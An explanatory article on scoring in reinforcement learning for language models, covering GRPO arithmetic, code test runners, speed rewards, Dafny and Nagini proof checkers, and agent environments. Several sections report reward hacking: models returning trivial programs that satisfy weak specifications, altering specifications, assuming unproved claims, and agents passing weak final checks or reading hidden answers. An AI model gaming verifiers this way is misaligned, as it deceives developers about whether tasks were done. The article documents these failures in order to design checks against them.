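# Scoring in reinforcement learning for language models: what it costs, and how code execution serves as the verifier

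## How a model is trained on tasks that can be checked

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score for how well it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pre-training needs only text to imitate, but reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's own answers. For many tasks in mathematics and programming, a computer program can do this by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the submitted code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

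The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including any tool calls. The verifier is the program or model that determines the reward, which is the number the training algorithm receives for a rollout. Scoring is everything done to turn a finished rollout into that number. Researchers also call scoring "evaluation", but that word more often means testing finished models on benchmarks, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) mostly uses it that way. Here it means scoring during training.

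### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of tasks. The policy attempts each task several times, sampling its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The verifier scores every attempt. The training algorithm then compares the scores of attempts at the same task and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, making higher-scoring attempts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then attempts the next batch.

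The model answers each question many times so that the algorithm can learn from the contrast between right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the repeated answers as measurements of how uncertain the model currently is about that question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step with 16 answers to each, or 512 answers per step. Over the run's 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers to score.

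*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides the system into a generator that produces the rollouts, an environment that returns the rewards, and a trainer that updates the weights. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "trainer" for generation and updating together, to distinguish both from the machines that score. That wider meaning is more useful for questions of cost. When the task involves code, the environment normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine for untrusted programs. The isolation is necessary because nobody has read the code before it runs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that creates a million files and exhausts the sandbox's memory; the surrounding system has to detect the failure and recover.

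### From reward models to verifiable rewards

Before RLVR, developers usually scored a language model's output by predicting what people would think of it, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OpenAI's version, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and researchers used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number in one forward pass, which is a single run of the text through a neural network. Zhu and colleagues note that this computing load stays fairly constant across training tasks and runs on the same graphics processors (GPUs) as the rest of training.

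The weakness of a reward model is that its score only approximates human preferences, and in OpenAI's project the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A heavily optimised policy can also find outputs that the reward model overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the task. *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking and the computation needed to retrain reward models as the reasons for not using them on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek still used them for general helpfulness and harmlessness, though only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the model's final stage of reinforcement learning.

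Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3* (November 2024). They replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, which covered school and competition mathematics and instructions whose constraints a short program could check. They did not run code written by the model, but they cited earlier research that had trained models on the results of executing programs, so the practice is older than the name. Adding a reward model's score to the verified reward gave noisier results and did worse on school mathematics than the verified reward alone.

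Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported a large gain from the approach. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from rule-based rewards for correctness and format, with no human-written solutions at that stage. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The project's data also included 17,000 competition programming questions and 8,000 bug-fixing problems, each with tests for the submitted code to pass.

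A reward model scores an answer in a single pass, but scoring code takes several stages on different hardware. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Peking University and ByteDance, describe two cases. When the task is to write CUDA code, which runs on Nvidia's GPUs, the system extracts the code from the model's answer and compiles it on ordinary processors, which takes tens of seconds. If the code compiles, the system runs it on a GPU for several more seconds. The program must have that GPU to itself, or the measurement would be unfair. For competition programming problems, the system extracts the code, compiles it if the language requires that, fetches the test cases from remote storage, runs the program and compares the outputs. How long scoring takes depends on what the policy wrote, since code that fails to compile never reaches the GPU. ByteDance says that for its heaviest workloads, scoring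 costs about as much as training.

### How rewards become an update

The algorithm cannot determine from a reward alone how much to adjust the policy, because passing a test that the policy nearly always fails is more informative than passing an easy one. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which both OpenAI and Lambert and colleagues used, therefore uses a second neural network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the second network and compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task. DeepSeek first ran it with a learned reward model and 64 samples per question, but the calculation is the same wherever the rewards come from. According to Chen and colleagues, most models with openly available weights now train with some variant of GRPO.

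The quantity that GRPO computes for each rollout is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task and three of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. For pass-or-fail rewards the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the size of the group and k the number of passes, so here it is √15/8, or 0.484. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three positive values and the five negative ones cancel exactly. The same calculation for other outcomes gives these figures:

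| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The algorithm applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or fragment of a word). When a program passes, the algorithm therefore reinforces its clumsy lines along with its good ones, and separates them only over time, by comparing many rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, assigns rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because the scale of the reward doesn't affect them.

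If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, as in the first and last rows of the table, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a uniform group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of success on the task and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is under 1% for a task the policy solves half the time, and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Applying the formula to measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. The estimate would differ for a stronger or weaker model than the one used to measure the solve rates. In a training run that Chen and colleagues carried out on software tasks, every rollout passed on 55% of the problems, on average, and the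 mean reward stayed flat.

*DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more tasks until the batch contains only mixed ones. The model's AIME score rose from 42 to 50 when its developers added this step, the last of several changes. The discarded groups still use compute, because the system has to generate and score all of their rollouts before it can tell that they are uniform.

A larger group of attempts is more likely to include both successes and failures, but it also means more rollouts to score. Developers usually take 8 or 16 attempts per task, according to Chen and colleagues, and take more for hard tasks such as GPU programming, where they mention 64. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts to get 95% of the update a very large group would give, while a task with a 5% success rate needs 69.

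Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it distorts training by weighting questions according to their difficulty, and the variant Dr. GRPO omits it. In the table, for example, the one failure in a group with seven passes gets an advantage of −2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that GRPO pushes hardest on tasks that are almost decided. That holds for single rollouts but not for the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a group's update is proportional to its standard deviation. For the same contrast between right and wrong answers, a group with three passes therefore still counts for more (0.484) than one with seven (0.331). Without the division, the update scales with the square of the standard deviation, so dividing raises the seven-pass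 group from 47% to 68% of the three-pass group's weight. This changes the emphasis, but less than the individual advantages suggest.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives a further error that neither version removes. Once the uniform groups are gone, the estimate understates the value of correct answers on hard tasks and overstates it on sufficiently easy ones.

### Verifiers and their errors

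Four kinds of verifier supply the rewards that this arithmetic takes as given. Answer matching extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a reference. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, the verifier reads the text between two tags and requires an exact match. A test runner executes submitted code against test cases. An environment check inspects the state in which an agent, a model working through tools, leaves the files, programs and services it acted on. A model judge is a language model that grades the output, and developers use one where no program can check it. Tu and colleagues warn, however, that in benchmark testing a small change, such as the order of the options, can move such verdicts by as much as the gains researchers report.

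The choice of verifier also limits which tasks a model can train on. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it had no reliable way to check them.

Verifiers sometimes reward a wrong output, which is a false accept, or fail a correct one, which is a false reject. Even answer matching can make both mistakes. To reduce the risk that a parser would misread a correct formula, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the questions. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for the whole number a + b + c. This makes false rejects rarer but still allows some false accepts, since wrong values of a, b and c can add up to the right total.

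A test runner's accuracy depends on the quality of its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek prepared tests for 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that do not publish their tests. A language model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The developers used submissions known to be correct to find and remove invalid tests, which would have caused false rejects. To reduce false accepts, they then selected tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. The tests may still miss mistakes that none of the wrong submissions contained.

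GRPO cannot detect such an error. If all eight programs in a group are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that program gets an advantage of +2.65, when the group should have contributed nothing. More thorough tests would catch more of these cases, but each test takes time to run, and the system may have to run it on millions of rollouts. How much of the computing in a training run goes to scoring, and how often are the resulting rewards wrong?

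## How running code produces a reward

A reward's accuracy and the resources needed to compute it both depend on the steps between the end of a rollout and the training algorithm receiving the reward. For most programming tasks, the verifier is a test runner. It can fail a program at several steps, and failures at different steps often get the same reward of zero.

### One program in a test runner

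Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a list of whole numbers and a target, and prints how many pairs in the list add up to the target. The policy writes some reasoning, then a short Python program that compares every number with every other.

The runner first has to find the program in the policy's answer, so developers ask for the code in a fixed form, such as a marked block at the end. If the runner finds nothing in that form, the rollout usually earns no reward, even if the answer contains correct code elsewhere. Early in training this can be the most common failure. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to return its code as JSON, a structured text format. About 70% of its outputs on held-out tasks were invalid JSON at the start of training, compared with 1–2% at the end. Tan gave invalid JSON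 a reward of −0.1 and code that failed to compile a reward of 0.

If the program is in a language such as C++ or Rust, the runner compiles it next, and any syntax or type error ends the process there. Python needs no separate compilation, so a syntax error appears when the interpreter loads the file, and many other mistakes appear only while the program runs.

The runner then fetches the test cases, each an input and its expected output. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system at Apple that uses 9,096 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The problems have 449,797 test cases, or about 49 each, and take up more than 500 gigabytes. The system uploads them once and then sends only links with each program. If a download fails, the runner should try again, because recording a failed test would give a correct program the reward of a wrong one.

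Next the runner starts the program in a sandbox, once for each test, and limits its memory and running time. The program fails a test if it crashes or exceeds either limit. The time limit is necessary because no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Zhou and colleagues set it at 10 seconds per test. A program that loops forever on all 49 tests of an average problem can occupy a processor for more than eight minutes, and it receives a reward of zero, as does a program with a missing bracket. Running the tests in parallel shortens the wait to 10 seconds but doesn't reduce the processor time.

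The time limit also helps define the task. Suppose the pair-counting problem has ten tests, eight with short lists and two with lists of a million numbers. The policy's program handles the short lists quickly, but a list of a million numbers has about 500 billion pairs to check, so the program runs out of time. Its method is correct but too slow, and competition problems often set their limits to exclude such methods. If the limit is too tight or the machine too busy, the runner will also fail programs that should pass.

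For each test that finishes, the runner compares the program's output with the expected output. This is enough when there is only one right answer, such as a count. If the task had asked for any one pair that adds up to the target, many answers could be valid, and a comparison with a single stored answer would reject most of them. For such tasks, Codeforces supplies checkers, which are separate programs that read the input and the output and check whether the output is acceptable. Apple's system compiles the checkers in advance and runs them in a second round, after the submitted programs have finished.

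Finally, the runner reduces the results to a number. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early scheme, gave −1.0 to a program that did not compile, −0.6 to one that stopped with an error while running, −0.3 to one that failed any test and +1.0 to one that passed them all. It also trained a second network to predict which of the four outcomes a program would reach, and used that network to estimate how much each token had contributed. *RLTF* (2023) divided the errors more finely, so that a syntax error could count against a single line while a timeout or runaway recursion counted against the whole program. Most current systems give 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

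### Partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward matches the goal, since a program that fails some of its tests is wrong. On hard tasks, however, every program in a group may get 0, and a group whose rewards are all the same contributes nothing to the update. Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward would distinguish between the programs. The table compares the two rewards for four attempts at the pair-counting task. The last column shows each fractional reward minus the group's mean (0.425), which GRPO computes before any division by the standard deviation.

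| Program | Short lists passed (of 8) | Long lists passed (of 2) | All-or-nothing reward | Fraction of tests passed | Fraction minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every pair | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.375 |
| Fast method, miscounts repeated numbers | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.175 |
| Always prints 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.125 |
| Never stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.425 |

The fractional reward separates the four attempts, but it favours the program that compares every pair, whose method will never be fast enough. The fast program needs only a small correction but gets less than half as much reinforcement. The imbalance grows with the number of easy tests. If there were 80 short lists instead of eight and each program passed the same share of them, the slow program would score 0.98 and the fast one 0.51.

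Partial credit for the fraction of tests passed also requires the runner to run every test. With an all-or-nothing reward, it can stop at the first failed test because no later result can change the reward.

Real test suites contain mostly easy tests. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled programs from the open model Qwen3-8B for competition problems in the TACO dataset, and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy, and more tests became easy during training. The model solved 29.4% of a set of Codeforces problems after training on the fraction of tests passed, compared with 31.6% after training on the all-or-nothing reward. In both cases it had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the results of running its code between attempts.

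Giving harder tests more weight seems an obvious remedy, but Wang and colleagues show why it isn't enough. With weighted tests and no division by the standard deviation, a program's advantage is a sum over all the tests:

advantage = sum of weight × (result − pass rate)

Each test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a test's pass rate is the share of the group's programs that pass it. In one example, a problem has 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 95% and a weight of 0.150, and one hard test with a pass rate of 20% and a weight of 0.670. Suppose a program passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones. Its result on the hard test is 0.8 above the pass rate, which adds 0.670 × 0.8, or 0.54. But it passes five fewer easy tests than the average program, which subtracts 0.150 × 5, or 0.75. The total is −0.21, so training makes the program less likely, even though it passed a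 test that 80% of the group failed.

Their method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

weight = e^(−2 × pass rate) ÷ number of tests with a similar pass rate

In practice the divisor is a smoothed estimate rather than an exact count. In the example, each easy test's weight falls to 0.0015 while the hard test's stays at 0.670. The same program's advantage becomes +0.53. VeRPO then adds this advantage to one calculated from an all-or-nothing reward, so that passing the whole suite remains the goal.

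With the all-or-nothing reward alone, 60–70% of groups were typically uniform, while VeRPO kept the figure below 25% for most of the training. The model's score on the Codeforces problems rose from 31.6% to 40.4%, though the average gain over six benchmarks was smaller, at 3.1 percentage points with repeated attempts and 1.3 with a single attempt. When Wang and colleagues removed partial credit but kept the rest of their method, which includes a smaller reward for success on later attempts, the model scored 34.7% on Codeforces. Partial credit therefore accounts for 5.7 of the 8.8 points gained there. Calculating the new rewards took only 0.1 seconds per training step, but that figure excludes the time spent running tests that could have been skipped under the all-or-nothing reward.

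### Speed as a reward

A program that passes every test may still be slower than it needs to be. To reward speed, the runner has to time the program, and the measured time depends on the machine as well as the code. In a project led from Meta's FAIR laboratory, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues studied why rewards for speed tend to fail and built a dataset, DMC-Optim, to make them work (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026).

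Noise causes much of the difficulty in timing programs. The tests in the competition dataset that Chambon and colleagues started from took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide which of two programs looked faster. The machines that generate rollouts are poorly suited to timing because other work uses their processors at the same time. When Chambon and colleagues timed the same programs repeatedly on those machines, a program's rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They therefore ran the code on a separate cluster that isolates each program. The speed of that service still drifted, and correcting for the drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

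Those programs ran on ordinary processors, but the same problem affects GPU kernels, the functions that a graphics processor executes. Two kernels on one GPU compete for its computing units, cache and memory bandwidth, so the time each takes depends on what the other is doing. A slower kernel could then earn the higher reward because the rest of its GPU was idle. The CUDA workloads that Zhu and colleagues describe therefore reserve a whole GPU for each measurement.

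The tests also have to reveal differences in speed. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 problems and kept 2,723 after cleaning. They generated 352,740 additional tests, mostly with large inputs, on which the running times of efficient and inefficient programs differ by more than the measurement noise. Only 1,302 problems had a wide enough spread of running times among human solutions, and 1,000 of these formed the training set.

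They then compared many ways of turning the times into a reward. The table gives some of their results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps. Each figure is the percentage of the model's programs that were correct, or that were correct and ranked among the fastest half or fastest 30% of human solutions.

| Reward during training | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Correct and in fastest 30% |
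|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on the original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness on the original and new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Higher reward for a shorter average time, if correct | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Separate scores for correctness and speed, added together | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Correct within 0.5 seconds per large test | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| Correct and ranked in the top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

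Rewarding a shorter time directly gained little speed and made the programs less often correct. Adding separate scores for correctness and speed reduced correctness further, because a fast but wrong program could still earn the speed score. With a reward for speed alone, the model stopped producing correct programs. The best results came from an all-or-nothing reward, given only if a program was correct and its average rank on the large tests was within the top 30% of human solutions. A graded score for speed did worse than this threshold. Chambon and colleagues think the threshold removes some of the timing noise before it reaches the update.

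A simple time limit of half a second did almost as well as the ranking. The 1.9-point difference in the fastest-half column is about what chance variation between two training runs could produce, by the paper's estimate. The limit has to suit the tests, however, since a two-second limit gave only 22.1% in the same column.

The ranking reward also worked for a larger model, CWM 32B. Its share of correct programs in the fastest half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, while overall correctness hardly changed. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the model's typical program was faster than that of a model trained only for correctness in 83% of comparisons, but the share of correct programs fell slightly, from 56.4% to 53.9%. Part of the speed came from better algorithms, whose running time grows more slowly as the input gets larger. The model found such improvements at a rate of 13%,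 compared with 22% for the fastest human programmers.

### Proof checkers and specifications

Even a large test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, but a proof checker can establish that a program has a stated property for all of them. The property is part of a specification, which consists mainly of preconditions that the inputs must meet and postconditions that the result must meet. For a function that searches a list for a value, the postconditions might state that the returned position holds the value and that no earlier position does.

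Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It turns the program and its specification into a set of logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver usually needs annotations in the code. For the search function, the author would add a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that nothing before the current position equals the value. Dafny rejects a correct program if the invariant is missing or too weak, or if the solver runs out of time. Nagini does the same for Python programs. In Lean, the author writes the proof and the system checks every step, which takes more work but allows a wider range of mathematics. Developers have used the result of Lean's check as a reward for training models to prove theorems. Tan describes one example, DeepSeek-Prover.

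Code execution guarantees only that a program satisfies the specification. A policy can therefore earn the reward without doing the task, either by altering the specification or by finding a trivial program that satisfies it.

The experiments in Tan's MIT master's thesis show how much the second possibility matters. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The scoring code also gave 0 to any program that changed the preconditions or postconditions or told Dafny to skip the proof. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. It then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks rose from 0.595 to 0.752. This suggests the model was overfitting, that is, adapting to its training tasks in ways that did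 not carry over to new ones.

The earlier rise was also less impressive than it looked. Tan examined the logged answers to five of the held-out tasks and found programs that satisfied the specification without solving the problem. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative result, and the model's program returned 0. Another task was to calculate the remaining area of a farm, but its specification contained a function that did this, and the model's program called it. Neither program had altered its specification, so both passed the check against cheating. Five tasks are too few to show how common this was, but Tan considered it serious enough to rebuild the dataset.

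Claude Opus 4.5 rated a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the original problem, and how much of the solution it revealed. Tan kept 1,149. On these filtered tasks, the same kind of training reached a held-out reward of 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. The 0.097 is an average reward, though Tan's abstract treats it as a pass rate. A program that only compiles receives 0.1, so a model whose programs nearly all compiled but never verified would average about the same.

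Tan contrasts that figure with a later run in which the model verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks. The later run used a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and allowed four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages in between. A fairer baseline is the same model before training, which verified 5.4%. The error messages seem to have helped little with revision, since only 0.9% of tasks in the logged held-out attempts succeeded after a failed first try.

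Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, focus on altered specifications and on the shortage of reward when nearly every proof fails. They trained models on Dafny programs and on Nagini programs that represent fixes to real Python projects. Their reward gives partial credit for the proof obligations that a program meets. It is a weighted average of the fractions met in five categories, which include postconditions, loop invariants and safety conditions such as array bounds. Thirty easy safety conditions therefore count for no more than one would, which avoids the imbalance that Wang and colleagues found with tests. The scoring system fixes the number of obligations before the policy begins, so the policy cannot raise its score by adding easy ones.

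An integrity audit then looks for cheating. It compares the submitted specification with the original, and it searches the program for statements that tell the proof checker to assume something without proof. The score is the weighted fraction of obligations met, adjusted as follows:

- plus 2 if the whole program verifies and passes the audit
- minus 1 if the specification has changed
- minus 3 if the program assumes what it should prove

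An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one scores at least 2. A program that verifies only because it changed the specification scores 0 at best, and one that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less. A policy that submits nothing gets −1.5, so an honest failure always scores higher than submitting nothing.

With this reward, the share of held-out Dafny tasks for which the largest model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward with all other settings the same. On the Nagini tasks, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

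The audit only detects changes to a specification, so it would not have caught the cowbell program, whose specification was too weak from the start. The Nagini specifications are at least more demanding than most, with a median of 117 lines and eight postconditions, compared with 16 lines and two postconditions for the Dafny tasks. As a check that does not depend on the specifications, Ma and colleagues had the model submit a patch for the real project along with its proof, then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, so the training improved ordinary code as well as proofs. More than a quarter of the patches still failed. The proof covers only the Nagini program that represents the fix, and the patch is separate code that can contain other mistakes.

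## How an agent's work is checked in its environment

Ma and colleagues tested their model's patches by running the project's own tests, which is also the usual way to score an agent that repairs software. Such an agent changes its environment instead of producing a single program. It may have edited files in several folders, started a service or altered rows in a database, and the verifier has to determine from those changes whether the agent completed the task.

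### Software repair

Most repair tasks follow a format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue, such as a bug report, with the pull request (a proposed code change) that the project accepted to resolve it. The benchmark uses only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains. The benchmark's developers ran the tests on the code before and after each change. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and pass after it, check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check whether a patch breaks anything else.

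Suppose a calendar library crashes on 29 February. It has 200 tests, two of which the developer added with the fix, so there are two fail-to-pass tests and 198 pass-to-pass tests. The system starts a container that holds the library as it was at the commit (saved version) just before the fix. The agent receives the text of the issue but not the two new tests. It searches the code, runs parts of it, edits some files and stops. The verifier then runs all 200 tests on the result:

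- A patch that handles leap years correctly passes every test and earns a reward of 1.
- A patch that handles only the year mentioned in the issue passes one of the two new tests and earns 0.
- A patch that switches off date validation passes both new tests. However, seven older tests expect an error for dates such as 31 April, and these now fail, so the patch earns 0.

An agent that changes nothing passes 198 of the 200 tests. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, this agent would get 0.99, and the patch that removed the validation would get 0.965. This partial credit would teach the policy to leave the code alone. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a model on repair and terminal tasks with an all-or-nothing reward.

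The agent may also have changed the machine it worked on, for example by installing a package or replacing the program that runs the tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, keep such changes out of the score. Their system extracts the agent's edits as a diff (a list of changed lines), applies it to the original project in a second, fresh sandbox, and runs the tests there. If the diff does not apply, the system tries two other methods of applying it.

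Starting another container takes time, and a fix that depends on a newly installed package will fail in the fresh sandbox. The diff also includes any edits to the project's own test files, so the verifier has to restore the originals before running them. The fail-to-pass tests are still based on one developer's fix and may reject a valid fix that differs from it. Audits of repair benchmarks have documented this problem.

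### Terminal tasks and the hidden final check

In a terminal task, the agent types shell commands, and the result can be anything on the machine, such as a running web server. A diff of source files cannot capture that kind of result, so the verifier has to inspect the sandbox where the agent worked.

Li and colleagues use tasks from a dataset that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, generated with a language model. Each task has a written instruction, a definition of the container and two test programs, one for the initial state and one for the final state. Suppose the instruction is to compress all log files older than 30 days and list them in a report. A rollout then goes through five steps:

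1. The system builds the sandbox and runs the initial check, which might confirm that the old logs exist and the report does not. If the check fails, the system abandons the rollout and records a fault in the environment, not a failure by the policy.
2. The agent works until it finishes or reaches its limit on turns or time.
3. After the agent exits, the system copies the final check into the sandbox.
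4. The system runs the check, which might test that the archive holds the right files, that newer logs are unchanged and that the report is accurate. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. The system deletes the check.

The final check is added to the machine only at the end because an agent with a shell can read files there and could otherwise copy the expected report. File permissions would not prevent this, since the agents run these tasks as root, the account with full control of the machine. Amazon's system also uploads the tests only at the end.

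Li and colleagues argue that this removes the main opportunity for reward hacking on terminal tasks. Their experiments compare training algorithms, not ways of checking, so they don't show how much cheating the check prevents. The check still runs on a machine that the agent controlled and could have altered. The fresh sandbox reduces this risk for repair tasks.

Ivison and colleagues use five kinds of final check:

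| What the check examines | Condition for passing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The output is identical to a stored reference | The contents of a file |
| A measurement | The value reaches a threshold | A program runs at least 1.3 times as fast as before |
| Harmful and harmless inputs | The program rejects all of the first and preserves all of the second | A filter that blocks attacks |
| Random inputs | The program's output always matches that of a reference program | A reconstruction of a program available only in compiled form |
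| A running service | It answers real network requests correctly | A web or mail server |

A threshold also lets developers adjust the difficulty of a task without rewriting it.

### Faulty environments

The initial check can also show which environments are broken before training begins. Li and colleagues tried to build all 14,601 environments in the dataset and ran the initial checks, retrying when errors seemed to come from their own infrastructure. They found that about 1,000 environments (6.9%) were invalid. Most of these (5.9% of the total) failed the initial check, which means either the sandbox lacks something the task assumes or the check is wrong.

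If every rollout in an environment fails, the rewards within each group are all the same, so the environment wastes compute but does little other harm. Occasional faults can do more damage. Suppose eight rollouts all repair a bug correctly, but one sandbox loses its connection before the tests finish. If the system records that rollout as a 0, GRPO strongly discourages a correct repair. Amazon's system marks such rollouts as aborted and removes them from the group before calculating advantages. The remaining seven have the same reward, so the group correctly has no effect on training.

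Ivison and colleagues skipped the common but expensive precaution of having a strong model attempt every task first, because training discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same score. About 40% of groups then contained no successful rollout. Each of those groups used 32 rollouts, and their zero scores don't show whether a task is impossible or just too hard for the policy.

An environment can pass its initial check and still have a poor final check. Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the same 14,601 tasks, and it labelled only 7.7% of them free of problems. It judged the final check too weak in 76.4%, meaning an agent could pass without completing the task. In another 10.9%, the answer or the tests were already in the sandbox at the start, so running the final check late offers no protection. Li and colleagues could not have found most of these faults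 because they ran only the initial checks.

The labels are one model's judgement, but a training experiment suggests that many of the problems were real. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the faulty checks or containers where it could, which left 13,565 usable tasks. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on the tasks before and after this repair, then tested it on two benchmarks of terminal tasks:

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite (% solved) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (% solved) |
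|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| Before repair | 59.8 | 27.3 |
| After repair | 65.6 | 29.6 |

The repair added 5.8 points on the first benchmark. The gain on the second was 2.3 points, which is small given the standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8 points. The model improved considerably even with the original checks, so a check that an agent could pass without finishing the task can still provide useful rewards. Ivison and colleagues did not have the repaired tasks labelled again, so the number of remaining weak checks is unknown.

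### Comparing the final state of a database

If an agent can act only through a fixed set of tools on a database, developers can specify the entire expected result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for 165 customer-service tasks at an online shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and has to follow a written company policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one.

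In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle. The reward is a product of two factors:

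reward = (database matches) × (replies contain the required information)

The first factor is 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one, where the only change is the return of the bottle. The second is 1 only if the agent's replies contain "54.04" and "41.64". If either factor is 0, the reward is 0.

The agent can look up any number of records and conduct the conversation in any order without affecting the comparison. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoForge*, chose this kind of reward for training at Alibaba because they had one correct sequence of tool calls for each task, but other sequences could be equally valid. Their system executes the known sequence once to produce the expected state, and rewards any rollout that ends in the same state.

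Because the agent's route isn't checked, harmful steps that don't affect the final data are also missed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids, and still receive full reward. So could an agent that read another customer's orders, or changed an address and then changed it back. The test of the replies is also loose, since an agent that gave both amounts but attached them to the wrong options would pass.

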